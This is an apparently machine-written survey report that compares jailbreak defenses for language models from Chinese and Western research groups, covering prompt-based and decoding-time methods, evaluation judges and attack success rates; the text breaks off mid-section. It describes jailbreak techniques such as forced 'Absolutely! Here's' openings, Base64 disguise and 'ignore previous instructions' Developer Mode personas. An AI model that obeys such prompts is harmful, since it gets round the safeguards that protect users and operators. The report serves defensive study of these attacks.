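# Jailbreak defenses from Chinese academic groups compared with Western safeguard work

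## What is a jailbreak defense, and whose work counts as Chinese or Western?

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, including those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation designed to make such a model give an answer it would normally refuse, and a jailbreak defense is any method meant to prevent this. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and researchers followed with their own attacks and defenses. University groups in China have published many of the defenses. In the United States and Europe, companies run classifiers that screen conversations with their chatbots, and researchers have developed adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them.

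Jailbreaking remains an unsolved problem. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it found universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. Experts now need more time to find them in some models.

### How a jailbreak works

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a mild example of a jailbreak. A user asks GPT-4 what tools would cut down a stop sign, and the model refuses. The user then sends the same question with an added instruction to begin the reply with "Absolutely! Here's", and the model answers. Other jailbreaks also combine a request the model would refuse with a change of form that leaves the request's purpose intact. The wording of the change matters, since a similar attack stopped working when the researchers replaced the prescribed opening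 with "Hello!"

Wei and colleagues traced such failures to two weaknesses in training. The first, "competing objectives", arises because a model learns to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. If a prompt tells the model to begin with agreeable words, the model follows this harmless instruction, and then continues with the answer because a refusal is improbable after such an opening. The second, "mismatched generalization", arises because safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the model learns language from. GPT-4 could read requests written in Base64, a computer encoding of text as letters and digits, but had probably never seen an example of refusing one.

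Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96 percent of the prompts in the 2023 tests, including all 32 that the researchers took from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. The tested models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, are long out of date, but the diagnosis has held up better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported new evidence for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine several disguises. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) adds that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer, which would explain why an attacker gains so much by controlling the opening.

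Making a model larger does not by itself solve the problem. Wei and colleagues argued that competing objectives come from what the training rewards, which scale does not change. Consistent with this, Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the AI Security Institute, that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks.

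Attackers can disguise a request in many ways. *SoK*, a 2026 survey from Shanghai Jiao Tong University by Xu, Hu and colleagues, sorts 34 published attacks into seven families.

| Family | What the attacker relies on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob-based | Automated search guided by the model's probabilities or internal signals | GCG, AutoDAN |
| Shuffle-based | Small surface changes to the text | Best-of-N |
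| LLM-based | A second language model that writes and revises prompts | PAIR, TAP |
| Strategy-based | Human-designed framing, such as role play or persuasion | DAN, DrAttack |
| Multi-round | Gradual steering over several turns of conversation | Crescendo, DeepInception |
| Flaw-based | A known weak spot, such as ciphers or less common languages | CipherChat, MultiJail |
| Template-based | Variations on a stock of ready-made prompts | GPTFuzzer |

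Other researchers classify attacks differently. In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) use five families and count PAIR and AutoDAN as template-based. A claim that a defense works against a given number of attack "types" therefore means little until one knows which attacks the researchers ran.

### Where a defense can act

The Shanghai survey also sorts 20 defenses by where they act, using five points between a user's message and the reply.

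A defense can first act before the model receives the message, when a filter checks the prompt and blocks it if it looks like an attack. A perplexity filter, one of the simpler kinds, flags text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of such filters and related tools, that this catches only attacks that leave unreadable strings in the prompt, as GCG does. Other filters are guard models, separate models that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is the best known.

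A defense can also be written into the model's instructions. Most chatbots receive a system prompt, standing text that the operator places before the user's message, and the operator can use it to tell the model to be cautious. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) do this in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* by wrapping the user's message in a "self-reminder" to answer responsibly.

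Developers can instead change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, by training it further on examples of safe behavior or on attacks. Seven of the 20 defenses in the survey work this way, more than any other kind. The extra training doesn't slow the model down in use, but developers have to repeat it for every new model.

A fourth group of defenses intervenes while the model is processing the prompt or producing the answer. SafeDecoding (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shifts the odds of the next token toward refusal. JBShield adjusts hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent text inside each layer of the model.

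Finally, a defense can check the finished answer and block or rewrite it before the user sees it. Some methods use a guard model here too, and others have the original model assess its own output.

Operators can combine these. A classifier safeguard, meaning a deployed system of one or more guard models or detectors that can block a conversation, may check both the prompt and the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that an attack on a model with any filter around it succeeds only if the filter lets the exchange through and the model gives a harmful answer. So they report the share of attacks that pass the filter separately from the share that succeed. The two shares can differ a good deal, because a model may refuse a prompt that its filter missed.

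Where a defense acts also determines what access it needs. An attacker or defender with white-box access can get at a model's weights and internal values, while one with black-box access sees only its inputs and outputs. A university group without a partnership can put a filter or a reminder around a commercial chatbot, but it cannot retrain the chatbot or edit its hidden states. To study defenses that require those changes, it has to use models whose weights are public.

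### How researchers measure a defense

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of jailbreak attempts that yield a harmful answer. From it researchers derive the defense success rate, the relative fall in attack success:

defense success rate = (ASR without defense − ASR with defense) / ASR without defense

If an attack works 60 percent of the time on the undefended model and 15 percent of the time on the defended one, the defense success rate is 75 percent. A fall from 4 percent to 1 percent gives the same figure, so the rate is hard to interpret without the two attack success rates used to calculate it.

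A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both measures but be useless, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests. For a detector, the measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags.

Every ASR also depends on a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Early studies often counted an answer as harmful unless it opened with a stock refusal phrase. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer, whatever its quality. StrongReject, a judge now in wide use, gives credit only for answers that are specific and convincing. So a vague reply to the stop-sign question could count as a successful attack in one paper and a failed one in another.

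Studies disagree about how far automated judges can be trusted. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on 730 answers that people had labeled. The best, JADES, matched the human labels on 92.3 percent of one dataset, which JADES's own developers had built, and 95.2 percent of the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from a team in Munich and Montreal, tested four judges against 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance.

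Part of the gap probably comes from which answers people labeled. The Munich and Montreal team asked them to label only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals. But those marked answers are the ones counted in a reported ASR, so errors among them matter most. These errors usually make attacks look stronger, and defenses weaker, than they are. Best-of-N is especially prone to this because it generates many answers, and one answer wrongly marked as harmful is enough for the attack to count as a success. ASRs from different judges are at best loosely comparable, whichever country the work comes from.

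The last distinction is between static and adaptive tests. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks made without reference to the defense. In an adaptive test, the attacker designs or optimizes attacks against the particular defense being tested. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that only adaptive tests can support a claim of robustness, since a real attacker will study the defense and try again. They also assume the attacker has plenty of computing power.

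A common practice between the two is to run a general attack program such as GCG afresh on the defended model, without changing it to target the defense. Nasr and colleagues do not count this as an adaptive test, although the program optimizes its prompts, because nobody has considered how the particular defense might fail. Wei and colleagues used "adaptive" more loosely, for any attacker who revises a prompt after seeing the model's replies.

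### Which country a paper belongs to

This report counts a defense as Chinese when its lead and corresponding authors work at institutions in mainland China, regardless of their names or origins. The lead author is listed first and has usually done most of the work; the corresponding author is responsible for the paper and often heads the research group. "Western" means work led from North America or Europe. The report labels work led from Hong Kong or from a company's laboratory as such.

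Other rules give different results. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization that follows AI safety work in China, collected papers with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI (2024) then identified 11 key research groups by looking at the last two or three authors on each paper. The list includes Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in Beijing, and a team at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, whose relevant research came from staff based in the United States. This approach suits a survey of everything connected with China, but it is too broad for a comparison between countries because the same paper could be counted on both sides.

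Three defenses show what the choice of rule does.

Self-reminder is the hardest to place. Its two lead authors, who contributed equally, were at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei. Their co-authors came from HKUST, Tsinghua University, Sony AI in Tokyo and Microsoft Research Asia, and the corresponding author was at Microsoft. The paper is best described as joint Hong Kong, mainland Chinese and Microsoft work, since "Chinese" would obscure the roles of Hong Kong and Microsoft and "Western" would fit even less well. It is therefore weak evidence for any claim about one country's research.

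JBShield is easier to classify. It is a Chinese defense developed with an American university. Six of its ten authors, including the lead and corresponding authors, were at Wuhan University. Two were at the University at Buffalo in the United States, and the others were at Xi'an Jiaotong University and City University of Hong Kong.

SafeDecoding is an American defense that could easily be misclassified as Chinese. Most of its authors have Chinese names, and the Shanghai survey lists it directly above JBShield in a table that gives no countries. But Xu, Jiang and colleagues all worked at American institutions: four at the University of Washington, one at Pennsylvania State University and one at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Counting SafeDecoding as Chinese would credit China with one of the better-known methods that act during generation.

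The survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues counts as Chinese work because everyone who wrote it is at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, except for one author at Microsoft. The survey by Wang and colleagues counts as Hong Kong work because it was led from HKUST, although it has a co-author at Renmin University in Beijing.

### Country or resources

Even when papers are sorted correctly, the label "Western" covers two kinds of institution. The Chinese papers come mostly from universities, while the Western work comes from universities and also from some of the richest companies in the world, which control their own models and can pay for large tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* had authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as at universities. It drew on a competition with more than 500 participants in red-teaming, which means trying to break a system on purpose. Few university groups could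 arrange a competition that large alone.

Western companies' results also differ from one another. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading American models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken. All four developers are American, so country cannot explain the difference. Davies attributes improvements in safeguards to engineering investment, and cites models for which the time experts needed to jailbreak them rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

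A gap between Chinese university papers and Western company systems may therefore reflect differences in money, staff and access to models more than any difference between Chinese and Western research. Comparing universities with universities removes some of these differences. For example, JBShield's team tested its defense on five open models against nine attacks, and SafeDecoding's team tested its defense on five open models against six.

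## Can an added instruction stop a jailbreak?

The simplest defense adds text to the model's input and requires no access to its weights. Groups in China published several versions in 2023 and 2024. In their tests, the added text stopped between less than a fifth and almost all of the attacks that had succeeded without it. Much of that variation comes from which model was used, and some from what the text makes the model do before it answers.

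### Self-reminder

Xie and colleagues based self-reminder on a common jailbreak technique. Of the 58 jailbreak prompts they studied, 57 gave ChatGPT a persona that did not have to follow the usual rules. They reasoned that if a prompt can get the model to adopt an unsafe role, text added around the prompt might keep the model in a safe role.

The operator places a short passage before the user's message, instructing ChatGPT to answer the query responsibly and avoid harmful or misleading content. The user's message follows unchanged, including any jailbreak in it. The operator then repeats the reminder in a final sentence, so the last text the model reads before answering is the operator's.

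The researchers took 76 jailbreak prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat. They dropped two that needed editing by hand and 16 that rarely worked on undefended ChatGPT. They combined each of the remaining 58 prompts with each of ten harmful instructions, five asking for misinformation and five for openly malicious material such as a phishing email. They ran the resulting 580 attacks five times on each model.

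| Model | ASR without reminder | ASR with reminder | Defense success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% | 77% |
| Llama-2 13B | 14.17% | 4.97% | 65% |
| Vicuna 13B | 86.69% | 69.62% | 20% |

Vicuna is the exception. Its developers built it from Meta's Llama without much emphasis on refusing harmful requests, and Xie and colleagues argue that a reminder can only bring out values a model has already learned. This is plausible because the reminder doesn't list harmful topics or give a rule for recognizing them. "Be responsible" therefore has to rely on behavior learned in earlier training, and Vicuna had learned little of that behavior.

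The attacks that still worked were mostly requests for misinformation. With the reminder in place, GPT-4 produced none of the openly malicious material in any of the five runs, but requests for false claims and rumors succeeded between about 6 and 15 percent of the time. A request for a false news story is often harder to recognize as harmful from its wording than a request for a blackmail letter. The reminder also did little against an attack that forges part of the conversation. When the researchers tried to extract email addresses with a prompt containing a made-up acknowledgment from ChatGPT, the success rate fell only from 93.2 to 80.0 percent.

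The judging was careful for its time. Xie, Yi and colleagues, in their *Supplementary Information for "Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminder"*, describe two automatic checks. In the first, they added a request to begin the answer with a set word, such as "YES", and looked for that word in the reply. In the second, they asked ChatGPT whether the reply contained the harmful content. When the two results differed, about one time in ten, a person decided. When the results agreed, they matched human labels more than 98 percent of the time. The added word may make the defense look slightly more effective than it is. On a sample of attacks, the reminder's defense success rate was 72 percent with the word and 66 percent without it.

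The reminder worked best when wrapped around the query, less well when placed only before it, and worst when placed only after it. Xie and colleagues suggest that models learn to take their role from the start of a text, because many training prompts state it there. Tone had a smaller effect than position, with a reminder that praised ChatGPT doing slightly better than one that warned it. They also tried two attacks written to make the model ignore the reminder, but it remained mostly effective.

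The reminder had little effect on ChatGPT's performance on ordinary tasks. Scores for translation and summarization hardly changed. The largest drop was on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another, where accuracy fell from 72.90 to 69.03 percent. The researchers think the reminder made ChatGPT more inclined to choose "neutral". These tasks provide almost no evidence about over-refusal, because none involves a subject that an overcautious model might refuse to discuss. The supplement has a few examples that do, including how to buy a gun legally in California. ChatGPT still answered, with more warnings and more talk about its responsibilities as an AI. The researchers did not measure how often the reminder led to over-refusal.

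Other groups have since used self-reminder for comparison. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University in Beijing tested it against a different set of attacks. Its defense success rate was again 20 percent on the same version of Vicuna 13B. On a slightly newer ChatGPT it was 58 percent, somewhat lower than in the original test.

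*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) is the most recent paper to report in favor of self-reminder. The two researchers, at universities in Bangladesh, tested attacks on seven open models but tried defenses on only two of them, with 20 attack prompts each. Self-reminder cut attack success from 50 to 10 percent on Mistral 7B and from 45 to 5 percent on Llama-3.1 8B. No other defense they tried did as well on both models. A keyword blacklist reduced attack success to 35 percent on Mistral and 25 percent on Llama, and a crude filter for odd-looking text stopped none of the attacks. Having the model paraphrase each prompt first worked as well as self-reminder on Llama but did not help on Mistral.

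These changes amount to eight of 20 prompts on each model, and the judge was poor, as Niloy and Rahaman acknowledge. It counted any answer of 50 characters or more as a successful attack unless it contained a phrase from a fixed list of refusals. The list used straight apostrophes, so a refusal typed with a curly apostrophe could count as a jailbreak. In the wider study of attacks, at least 49 of Llama-3.1's 102 supposed failures were refusals of this sort. Some of that model's apparent improvement could therefore come from a change in how it worded its refusals. Niloy and Rahaman also put their reminder only before the query, which Xie and colleagues had found to be the weaker arrangement. They did not check whether the reminder made the models refuse harmless requests.

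### Putting safety above helpfulness

Self-reminder tells a model that safety matters, but not what to do when a jailbreak sets safety against helpfulness, which the Tsinghua group considered an important gap. Goal prioritization tells the model which aim comes first. It is a Chinese defense, since five of the paper's six authors, including the lead and corresponding authors, were at Tsinghua and the other was at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab.

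The prompt begins with the rule that safety outranks helpfulness. It then gives two worked examples, one in which the model answers a harmless question and one in which it refuses a harmful one. For each new query, the model must first write a short analysis of whether answering would break the rule, and then write its final response. The operator can hide the analysis from the user.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions to make 1,000 attacks. These are the attack success rates for six of the seven models they tested:

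| Model | Undefended | Self-reminder | Goal prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64.5% | 51.6% | 20.8% |
| Vicuna 33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |

In the Vicuna rows, the defense success rate of self-reminder fell from 24 percent on the smallest model to 17 percent on the largest, as one might expect if the defense relies on alignment. The rate for goal prioritization rose from 39 to 72 percent over the same range. A model with little safety training can apparently do much better if it is good at following instructions and the prompt spells out what to do, though it still ends up well behind ChatGPT.

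Removing either the examples or the written analysis raised the attack success rate on ChatGPT to about 11 percent, so both contribute. The exact wording matters less, since the rate averaged 4.5 percent across seven versions of the prompt. The group also wrote four attacks that told ChatGPT to put the user's request first, and these raised the rate to 7.8 percent.

The defense reduced the quality of small models' answers. The researchers had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to harmless questions with those of an older OpenAI model. On one set of questions, Vicuna 7B won 72.5 percent of comparisons without the defense and 50.0 percent with it. ChatGPT's win rate fell from 96.3 to 87.5 percent on that set and by one point on another. Part of the loss may come from shorter answers, which GPT-4 could have rated lower.

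Developers who can retrain a model can use a second version of this defense. They pair each harmful request with two opposite instructions, one putting safety first and one putting helpfulness first, and train the model to refuse under the first and comply under the second. The contrast is meant to make the model base its response on the instruction, whereas ordinary training might only teach it to refuse certain prompts. On Llama-2 13B, this reduced attack success to 6.6 percent, compared with 20.3 percent after ordinary refusal training. When the training data contained no jailbreaks, the rates were 34.0 and 56.8 percent, respectively. However, this method also trains the model to give harmful answers, which an attacker could presumably exploit by inserting the helpfulness-first instruction.

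### Showing the model how to refuse

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced in-context defense, which relies on examples alone. The operator puts one or two invented exchanges before the user's query, each showing a harmful request and a refusal, and the model tends to follow the pattern. The examples need not match the query's subject. Four of the five authors, including the lead and corresponding authors, were at Peking University, and the fifth was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

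They also tried to explain why so few examples should be enough. Their model of a language model is a mixture of two sources of text, one harmful and one safe:

P = λ · P_harmful + (1 − λ) · P_safe

Here λ is the weight of the harmful source, which safety training makes small. A refusal is more probable under the safe source than under the harmful one. Each example of a refusal is therefore evidence that the conversation comes from the safe source, and it multiplies the odds in that source's favor by at least e^Δ, where Δ measures how easily the two can be told apart. To bring the expected harm within ε of the safe source's level, it is enough to have k examples, where

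k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

An attacker can do the same with examples of compliance, and then ln(1/λ) replaces ln(1/(1 − λ)). If λ is 0.01, the attacker's term is about 4.6 and the defender's about 0.01, so the defender of a well-aligned model needs fewer examples. If λ is 0.9, the defender's term rises to about 2.3 and the attacker needs fewer. This is a more formal version of the idea that a reminder needs an aligned model to work.

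The proof assumes that earlier conversation never changes what either source would produce, only the balance between them. This is a strong assumption for jailbreaks, many of which work by manipulating the conversation. Even so, the defense gave encouraging results in practice, cutting the success rate of the automated GCG attack on Llama-2 from 21 percent to zero. Wei, Wang and colleagues reported that it added no more than 2 percent to computation. Their matching attack, built from examples of harmful answers, succeeded 81 percent of the time on GPT-4.

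### Asking what the user really wants

Intention analysis starts from the idea that a long jailbreak distracts the model from the harmful request inside it. The defense makes the model find that request before it does anything else. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, carry this out in two passes:

1. The model reads the user's message with an instruction to identify its purpose, paying attention to safety, ethics and law. It must begin with "The essential intention of the query is" and must not answer yet.
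2. The operator returns the whole exchange to the model with a new instruction to keep that intention in mind and answer the original message, while adhering strictly to safety policy.

A cheaper form puts both instructions into a single prompt, so that the model states the intention and answers in one pass.

The lead and corresponding authors were at Wuhan University, so the work counts as Chinese, but the other two authors were in Sydney and Singapore and the funding came from Singapore. They tested eight models against five main attacks. Three of the attacks rely on elaborate role play or invented scenes, and the other two, GCG and AutoDAN, use automated search. They could not run AutoDAN on MPT, DeepSeek or GPT-3.5. Average attack success rates were as follows:

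| Model | Undefended | In-context defense | Self-reminder | Intention analysis, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79.0% | 32.4% | 48.0% | 2.85% |
| Vicuna 13B | 82.1% | 53.0% | 49.8% | 1.11% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 72.5% | 11.6% | 21.9% | 2.92% |
| MPT 30B | 70.0% | 45.6% | 51.3% | 8.34% |
| DeepSeek 67B | 60.0% | 29.2% | 5.40% | 3.73% |
| Llama-2 7B | 23.5% | 0.20% | 1.03% | 0.03% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.8% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.06% |
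| GPT-3.5 | 3.96% | 0.31% | 0.78% | 0.16% |

All three prompts worked almost perfectly on the last three models, which were the most resistant to begin with. Intention analysis did better than the other two on the weaker models, especially Vicuna, where a plain reminder had helped very little.

The defense had moderate drawbacks. An average query to Vicuna 7B took 17.3 seconds with the defense, compared with 10.2 undefended and 15.0 with self-reminder. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 1.5 points. Zhang, Ding and colleagues conclude that helpfulness did not suffer significantly, but there was a nontrivial drop in the share of harmless queries on which a judge preferred the model's answer, from 78.8 to 69.6 percent for Llama-3 and from 86.4 to 78.6 percent for DeepSeek.

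The one-pass form took about as long as no defense, and on Vicuna it worked nearly as well as the two-pass form against one set of role-play attacks. On ChatGLM 6B, 39.0 percent of those attacks got through with one pass, compared with 6.12 percent with two passes and 45.8 percent with no defense, so a small model seems to need two separate passes.

It is less clear that the protection comes from finding the right intention. In one experiment the researchers replaced every intention the model had written with a meaningless placeholder, and in another with random tokens. Protection weakened, but attack success on a large set of role-play prompts stayed below 10 percent. The researchers attribute the remaining protection to the format of the exchange. Much of it may instead come from the second instruction, which repeats the demand for safety after the model has read the jailbreak, as the closing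 line of a self-reminder does.

Intention analysis has done less well in newer tests. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared both forms of it with the paper's own defense, SENTINEL, which halts an answer when it detects harmful intent. The paper is joint Australian and Chinese work, with its lead author in Sydney and its corresponding author in Xi'an. The two-pass form held up well against GCG, which succeeded 1.00 percent of the time on Llama-3.1 8B and 2.67 percent on Qwen2.5 14B. It did worse against AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, which wrap the request in long role-play scenarios and succeeded about 9 percent of the time on Llama and 12 to 13 percent on Qwen. Against the one-pass form, these two attacks succeeded 15 to 24 percent of the time.

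Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to instructions in the jailbreak that cancel earlier ones. A prompt may open by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and act as an unrestricted "Developer Mode" version of itself. The request to analyze the user's intention is one of those previous instructions, so the model may ignore it and play the role. In one of their examples, the model correctly identified the intention in the first pass but then wrote the harmful text, and refused only in the second pass. The user would have seen the harmful text unless the operator hid the first pass.

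That example also suggests one reason the two sets of results differ. Zhang, Ding and colleagues judged only the final reply, and for most attacks they looked for stock refusal phrases, while Chen and colleagues used a trained classifier. The two groups also tested different models. The newer comparison comes from a group with a competing method, and it gives no attack success rates without a defense for Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, so readers can't calculate what proportion of attacks the defense stopped. Still, the failure it describes is easy to understand, and it could affect any defense made up of instructions that an attacker can tell the model to ignore.

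### Finding the words by optimization

People wrote the basic versions of all four prompts by hand. A Western counterpart, Robust Prompt Optimization, has a program search for the text. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, treat the problem as a contest between a jailbreak and a defensive suffix, a string of tokens that the operator appends to the user's prompt. The program alternates between two steps:

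1. It adds the current suffix to a harmful prompt, applies jailbreaks to the result and selects the one that does the most damage.
2. It changes tokens in the suffix to make the model more likely to refuse under that jailbreak.

The program looks for the suffix that minimizes the model's loss on a refusal when the jailbreak is chosen to maximize that loss. A suffix can only change by whole tokens, so the program decides which ones to swap using gradients, which indicate how the loss responds to changes in the input. GCG finds its attack strings in much the same way. The approach also resembles adversarial training, except that it changes the text and keeps the model's weights fixed. Even though the search includes an attacker, the finished suffix may still fail against one who studies it.

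Chen and colleagues also tested this defense. On Vicuna 7B, the suffix cut the success rate of GCG from 81.67 to 20.00 percent and that of AutoDAN from 84.67 to 10.00 percent. These are large reductions for a model that barely responded to a plain reminder, though the reminder was tested against different attacks and on a different version of Vicuna. The suffix also made Vicuna wrongly refuse far more harmless questions. The refusal rate rose from 5.34 to 32.44 percent on harmless questions that sound risky and from 0.53 to 4.26 percent on everyday ones.

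Xie and colleagues also used GPT-4 to optimize their self-reminder, so automatically optimized prompts are not limited to Western groups. In each round, GPT-4 received five attacks that had beaten the current reminder, suggested why they had worked, and rewrote the text. After at most ten rounds, the researchers kept the version that let the fewest attacks through on a separate training set. This version, a few sentences of ordinary English, did better than the handwritten one on the test attacks. The method needs only ChatGPT's answers, whereas Robust Prompt Optimization needs gradients from at least one open-weight model.

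## Can a defense steer the answer while it is being written?

An attacker can use a jailbreak to tell a model to ignore the operator's instructions, but will find it harder to cancel a defense that changes how the model picks its words, because most such defenses don't rely on instructions. To use one, the operator usually needs access to the model's probabilities or hidden states.

### Why the opening matters so much

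A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while other rules choose at random from the few most probable. The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one. Ordinary decoding never deletes a token, so an opening such as "Sure, here is" influences everything after it.

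Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), from Princeton and Google DeepMind, measured how much depends on these first tokens in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The safety-trained Llama-2 7B began 96.1 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time, but only 2.1 percent when the researchers forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety-trained models almost never gave harmful answers on their own, but did so more than half the time once the researchers had supplied enough of a harmful opening.

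Qi and colleagues blame training for this weakness. People rarely write training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Once a model learns to open with a refusal, it also receives almost no penalty for what it would have written after a different opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way. If safety depends mostly on how an answer opens, a defender may need to control only a few tokens.

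### Borrowing the opening from a safer model

SafeDecoding, the American defense by Xu and colleagues, uses a second model to steer the answer while it is being written. The team noticed that when a jailbreak succeeds, tokens that would begin a refusal are often still among the most likely candidates, just below "Sure", so the defense has to move them to the top.

SafeDecoding first needs an expert model, which is a copy of the original model with extra safety training. The researchers wrote 36 harmful requests covering 18 kinds of harm, had the original model answer each one twice, and used GPT-4 to keep only the refusals. Fine-tuning on these examples, 72 at most, took less than a minute, so the method needs some training, but very little. The refusals come from the original model because training on refusals from elsewhere could change the expert's word choices so much that the two models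 would share few sensible candidates for the next token.

Both models then read the user's prompt, and a program combines their predictions:

1. It goes down each model's list of likeliest tokens until the two lists have at least five tokens in common. Only the shared tokens remain as candidates.
2. It gives each candidate x a new value, P(x) = p_original(x) + α · (p_expert(x) − p_original(x)), and rescales the values to add up to 1. The researchers set α to 3.
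3. It picks a token and repeats the process once. After two tokens, the original model continues alone.

Suppose that under a jailbreak the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.20, while the expert gives them 0.45 and 0.40. (These numbers are invented.) The new values are:

- "Sure": 0.60 + 3 × (0.45 − 0.60) = 0.15
- "Sorry": 0.20 + 3 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.80

If these were the only candidates, rescaling would give "Sure" 16 percent and "Sorry" 84 percent. The answer would open with a refusal even though both models preferred "Sure", because an α above 1 exaggerates the difference between them. This exaggeration may also explain why SafeDecoding did better than the expert alone, which PAIR still jailbroke 18 percent of the time. On a harmless prompt the two models should mostly agree, so the formula changes little.

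On Vicuna 7B, the researchers compared SafeDecoding with two of the prompts from the previous section. The table gives attack success rates. SAP30 is a collection of partly machine-written attack prompts.

| Attack | Undefended | Self-reminder | In-context defense | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 42% | 70% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 48% | 54% | 4% |
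| DeepInception | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SAP30 | 83% | 45% | 47% | 9% |
| GPTFuzzer templates | 40% | 35% | 38% | 5% |

Self-reminder roughly halved the success rates of GCG, PAIR and SAP30, while SafeDecoding brought the rates for all six attacks below 10 percent. SafeDecoding depends on the model having some tendency to refuse. On Dolphin, an uncensored model built from Llama-2, DeepInception succeeded every time with or without SafeDecoding, and SAP30's success rate fell only from 89 to 65 percent.

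The judging method also makes the defense look somewhat better than it is. It counted an answer as a refusal if the answer contained any phrase from a fixed list. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then complied, and a judge of this kind would score those responses as safe. On Guanaco, another open model, DeepInception's success rate fell from 100 to 2 percent, but GPT-4's average harmfulness rating for the answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 4.34 to 2.54. The Vicuna results look more reliable, since no attack in the table had an average rating above 1.44 with the defense on.

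SafeDecoding adds 7 percent to the time per token on Vicuna and 3 percent on Llama-2. How often it makes a model refuse harmless requests is less certain. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of how well a model follows instructions, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama-2's from 6.38 to 6.07. The expert model alone scored 3.46 on the Vicuna test because it refused many harmless requests, so mixing the two models for only the first two tokens clearly preserves much of the original model's helpfulness. But MT-Bench covers subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and Xu and colleagues did not report a refusal rate for harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025), which proposes a rival method, argues that defenses of this type often behave unpredictably on such questions.

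### Steering without a second model

ROSE gets a similar contrast out of a single model. It is a Chinese defense: Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, had their lead and corresponding authors at Wuhan University and the other two in Sydney and Singapore. The model processes each query twice, once under a normal system prompt and once under a reversed one that tells it to be harmful and dishonest. At every step, the program subtracts part of the second set of logits from the first:

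new logit = logit under normal prompt − α · logit under reversed prompt

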